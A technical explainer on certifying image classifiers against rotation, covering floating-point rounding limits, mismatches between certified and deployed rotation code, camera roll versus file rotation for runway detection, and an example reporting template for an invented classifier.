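For a single layer, a standard limit on the rounding error of a sum of N products, added in any order, is roughly

N · 6 · 10⁻⁸ · (sum of the products' absolute values).

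With 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 50, the limit on the rounding error is 0.003, so the margin would have to exceed 0.006. Later layers can amplify the error, so a full proof has to track it through the network, as it does the bounds on the pixels. Some fast convolution methods, such as Winograd's, do more than reorder the sum and have larger errors, so they need their own limit.

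A check that takes less compute is to run the classifier on the certified images at several batch sizes, on each machine and in double precision. If no score changes by more than 0.00001 and no certified margin is below 0.01, a label is unlikely to change, though this doesn't rule it out. If a label does change, the certificate doesn't hold for the deployed software.

Jia and Rinard also suggest removing the cause of the problem by using quantized networks, which calculate with whole numbers and so get the same sum in any order. Szász and colleagues expect that a sound verifier for deployed networks will have to make strong assumptions about the hardware and software in use. If a system always added in the same order, bounds calculated in that order, with the same precision and rounding rules, would be sound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026)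 continues work on the problem.

### Comparing the certified rotation with the real one

A certificate's proof can be correct but apply to a different rotation from the one the deployed code performs. The simplest test is to rotate the same image with the verifier's code and the deployed code, then subtract the results. Any difference larger than rounding error means the certificate covers different images from those the deployed code produces.

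**Interpolation and border fill.** A network can be sensitive to how the border of a rotated image is filled. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks with black borders and tested them with mirrored ones, and vice versa, and accuracy dropped significantly in both cases. They also padded images with enough black to keep every corner in view during rotation. The padding lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the worst of 31 angles from 24.7% to 12.4%, so lost corners did not explain the harm from rotation.

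**Centre and cropping.** Turning a picture by θ about a point that is d pixels from the intended centre adds a shift of

2 · d · sin(θ/2).

A certificate for rotation alone does not cover the shift caused by rotating an image about the wrong point. If the centre of rotation is off by half a pixel both horizontally and vertically, its distance d from the true centre is about 0.71 pixels, and a 30° rotation adds a shift of 0.37 pixels. If the software crops the image first and the crop is 16 pixels off-centre, a 10° rotation adds a shift of 2.8 pixels.

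The matrix for rotation with rescaling printed in the GeoRobust paper multiplies the cosines by the scale factor but not the sines. With a factor of 0.9 and an angle of 20°, it rotates the image by 22.0° and scales it by 0.91. Actually rotating the image by 20° and scaling it by 1.1 would require settings outside the stated range, so if the software follows the printed formula, the search never tries that combination.

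The largest mismatch arises when a certificate that covers rotations of an image file is applied to a camera that itself rotates. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways while an aircraft lands. If the aircraft rolls by 10°, the camera records real ground and sky in the corners of the image. If software rotates a square image by 10°, it has to fill in about 7% of the new picture. The camera also samples the scene directly, whereas the software blends pixels that the sensor has already recorded. An aircraft that rolls usually moves at the same time, which changes the view in ways that rotating the file cannot reproduce.

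One can test for this by photographing the same scene at known roll angles. A wrong label inside the certified range would show that the proof doesn't cover the aircraft, though it could still hold for the files. If each pixel differs by at most a known amount between the photographs and the rotated files, a verifier can widen its pixel bounds by that amount and certify the rotation and the difference together. That amount is measured, so the result is only as reliable as the sample of photographs.

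Runway detection also needs a different property, because a detector returns the runway's position, which should rotate with the image. A classifier's certificate covers only the label. Cohen and colleagues name object detection as the next step for their method.

### A template for reporting a certificate

The entries below describe an invented classifier that decides whether a runway is in view.

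| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Network file "runway-3", input 129 × 129 grey pixels, labels "runway" and "no runway" |
| Pictures covered | 500 listed test pictures, each certified separately |
| Transformation | Stored file turned by any angle from −10° to 10° about the exact centre, bilinear interpolation, zeros outside the frame, no later crop |
| Property | The label is correct at every angle |
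| Method | Linear pixel bounds with a proven slope limit, in twenty 1° pieces that include both ends of the range |
| Assurance | Deterministic (a statistical method would state its α here) |
| Clean accuracy | 470 of 500 (94%) |
| Certified accuracy | 410 of 500 (82%) |
| Counterexample search | 2,001 angles per picture, 0.01° apart, using the deployed code; wrong labels for 25 of the 470, none of them certified |
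| Undecided | 35 of 500 |
| Arithmetic | Single precision, one picture at a time, on a named processor; proven rounding limit 0.002 per score, smallest certified margin 0.05 |
| Not covered | Rolling cameras, shifts, other pictures, the position of the runway |
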